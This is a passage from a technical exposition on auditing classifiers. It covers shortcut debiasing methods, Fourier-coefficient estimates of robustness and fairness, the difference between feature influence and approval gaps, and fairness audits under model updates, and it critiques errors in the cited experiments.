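Debiasing methods try to stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts. Mohammad and Younis compared ordinary training with six alternatives that don't need group labels, which the ordinary ship photographs lack. After ordinary training, the hull's share was 39% on this set of ships. Five of the alternatives raised it by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. The sixth, which pastes ships onto other backgrounds, raised it by 6.9 points. The comparison could only detect changes of about four points or more, so a smaller reduction is still possible.

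The planted tests make this result less surprising. JTT, one of the six, had hardly reduced the reliance on a planted hull either (from 0.56 to 0.53). The methods that worked there, GroupDRO and DFR, used information about which pictures had the wrong hull. The result for a method that replaces half of the hulls at random during training is more puzzling. This method should train a network to ignore hulls, but neither the hull's share nor its absolute influence fell. Either the training failed or the measure doesn't detect the kind of change it produced, and we can't tell which without a planted truth.

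It's also unclear whether the share should fall, because some types may really have distinctive hulls, and using these would be sensible. Mohammad and Younis claim to measure sensitivity, not to show that it is a fault. Both questions remain open for ordinary photographs, but planting a shortcut settles them because whoever plants it knows where it is and that it is misleading.

### Auditing robustness and fairness with coefficients

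An audit usually checks a specific property of a classifier, such as whether it treats two groups equally, rather than everything the classifier relies on. Ajarra and colleagues calculate three such properties from the large coefficients their search finds. The three calculations use different parts of the spectrum.

| Property | What the audit measures | Coefficients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How often random errors change the label | All, squared and weighted by degree |
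| Individual fairness | How often similar people get different labels | All, squared and weighted by the number of features that may differ |
| Group fairness | The gap between two groups' approval rates | The degree-1 coefficient of the group |

For robustness, suppose each feature is wrong with probability (1 − ρ)/2. We saw earlier that

Pr[ label changes ] = 1/2 · ( 1 − Σ_S ρ^|S| · f̂(S)² ).

The sum is the noise stability, as *A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs* (2026) also states, so it is high when the label rarely changes. Ajarra and colleagues instead give it as the probability that the label changes. If ρ = 1, the sum is 1, even though there are no errors and no label can change. For the original bank with 10% errors, the sum is 0.76, while the label changes for only 11.8% of applicants.

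For individual fairness, let L be the set of features in which similar people may differ. Features outside L never change, so we replace |S| in the formula with the number of features in both S and L. If L contains only one feature and we always flip it (ρ = −1), the result is the influence of that feature.

The answer depends on who counts as similar. Many audits compare each person with a neighbourhood of the nearest records in the data. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that the reliability of these audits depends heavily on the geometry of those neighbourhoods.

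Coefficients that the search misses can seriously distort estimates of the first two properties. For example, a search with a threshold of 0.2 finds no coefficients for the majority vote of 101 features. The formula then gives a 50% chance of a changed label at any error rate, although the true chance at a 10% error rate is about 20%. Introducing errors into random inputs and comparing the labels avoids this problem and takes no more pairs of inputs than estimating an influence.

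### How accurate was the auditor?

Ajarra and colleagues tested their auditor on three types of model for each of three datasets: COMPAS, students' school performance and drug consumption. They took the value on the entire dataset as the truth and compared the auditor with uniform sampling. Each cell gives the average error in the approval gap, first for uniform sampling and then for the auditor.

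| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.077, 0.006 | 0.225, 0.147 | 0.077, 0.006 |
| Student performance | 0.132, 0.030 | 0.225, 0.147 | 0.077, 0.006 |
| Drug consumption | 0.254, 0.220 | 0.116, 0.040 | 0.127, 0.120 |

The auditor has the lower error in all nine cells, but the neural network and random forest results for the student data are identical to those for COMPAS. The datasets are unrelated, so this looks like a copying error, and the table may contain fewer than nine separate comparisons. The auditor's advantage also varies a lot, and on the drug data it reduced the error for the random forest only from 0.127 to 0.120.

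The robustness results may also rest on an unfair comparison. With 1,000 samples from COMPAS and ρ = 0.30, the error was 0.333 for uniform sampling and 0.078 for the auditor. The standard error of an average of 1,000 labels, or of products of labels, is at most about 0.03, so chance can't plausibly explain an error ten times as large. Perhaps the uniform method sampled from all possible inputs, while the true value came from real records. If so, the fair comparison would be with random sampling from the records, which the experiment doesn't include.

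These tests are also narrower than those with planted shortcuts, because they check only whether the auditor reproduces a number that one could calculate from the full dataset. They don't check whether that number shows what the classifier relies on.

### Why influence and group fairness differ

Let x1 = +1 for members of one group and −1 for members of the other, and suppose that all inputs are equally likely. The degree-1 coefficient of x1 is half the difference between the two groups' average labels. An average label is twice the approval rate minus 1, so

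approval gap = | f̂({1}) |.

If the groups differ in size, with a share α of applicants in the first, we use the rescaled feature φ1 from the section on biased features. The average of f·φ1 is then √(α(1 − α)) times the difference in average labels, so

approval gap = | average of f·φ1 | / ( 2√(α(1 − α)) ).

This holds even if the group is correlated with other features.

A feature's influence can be large even when the gap in approval rates between groups is zero. In the switching rule ("if x1 then follow x2, otherwise follow x3"), x1 could instead be the applicant's group, so that the bank judges one group by income and the other by repayment record. If it approves half of each group, the gap is zero. But changing only the applicant's group would change half of all decisions, with as many switching to approval as to rejection, so the approval rates would stay the same.

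The opposite can happen if features are correlated. Suppose a bank approves exactly the applicants with high incomes, regardless of group, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other have high incomes. The group has zero influence, but the approval gap is 60 percentage points. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the classifier uses the group. If the features are independent, the gap can't exceed the influence, so a large gap does show that the classifier uses the group, but a gap of zero still doesn't show that it ignores the group.

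Ajarra and colleagues propose "membership influence" to connect the two ideas. It is the probability that a random member of one group and a random member of the other get different labels. But two such people usually differ in much more than their group. If the classifier copies x2 and ignores the group, x1, they get different labels half the time, even though changing a person's group would never change their label.

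The paper treats the two probabilities as equal when deriving its formula for the approval gap. For this classifier, the formula as printed gives a gap of √2, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, and the true gap is zero. The experiments presumably calculated the gap another way.

### Audits of models that change

A firm may replace its model after an audit. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which replacements would keep the same approval gap. Their method no longer uses Fourier coefficients. The auditor receives the class of models from which the firm will choose its replacement, along with random inputs labelled by the current model, and searches the class for models with the same gap.

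Estimating the current model's gap is easy, but the auditor must also estimate every candidate's gap from the same sample. The number of samples needed depends on how many different gaps the candidates can produce on a given set of people. With two people from one group and one from the other, there are eight ways to assign labels but only five different gaps, because some assignments give the same gap. For example, approving everybody and denying everybody both give zero. Ajarra and Basu use the number of different gaps to define a complexity measure that is never larger than the corresponding measure for learning the whole classifier.

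In the experiments, a firm replaces a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's text that the error stayed below 0.005. An error of 0.023 is about what chance alone would produce with 1,000 random samples, so it is more believable than the much larger errors for uniform sampling in the earlier paper.

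Keeping the gap fixed places few limits on how the new model makes decisions. A bank that approves everyone with a high income, regardless of group, could adopt the switching rule instead. Under the uniform distribution, the gap would remain zero, so the audit would allow the change even though the influence of the applicant's group would rise from zero to 1/2.
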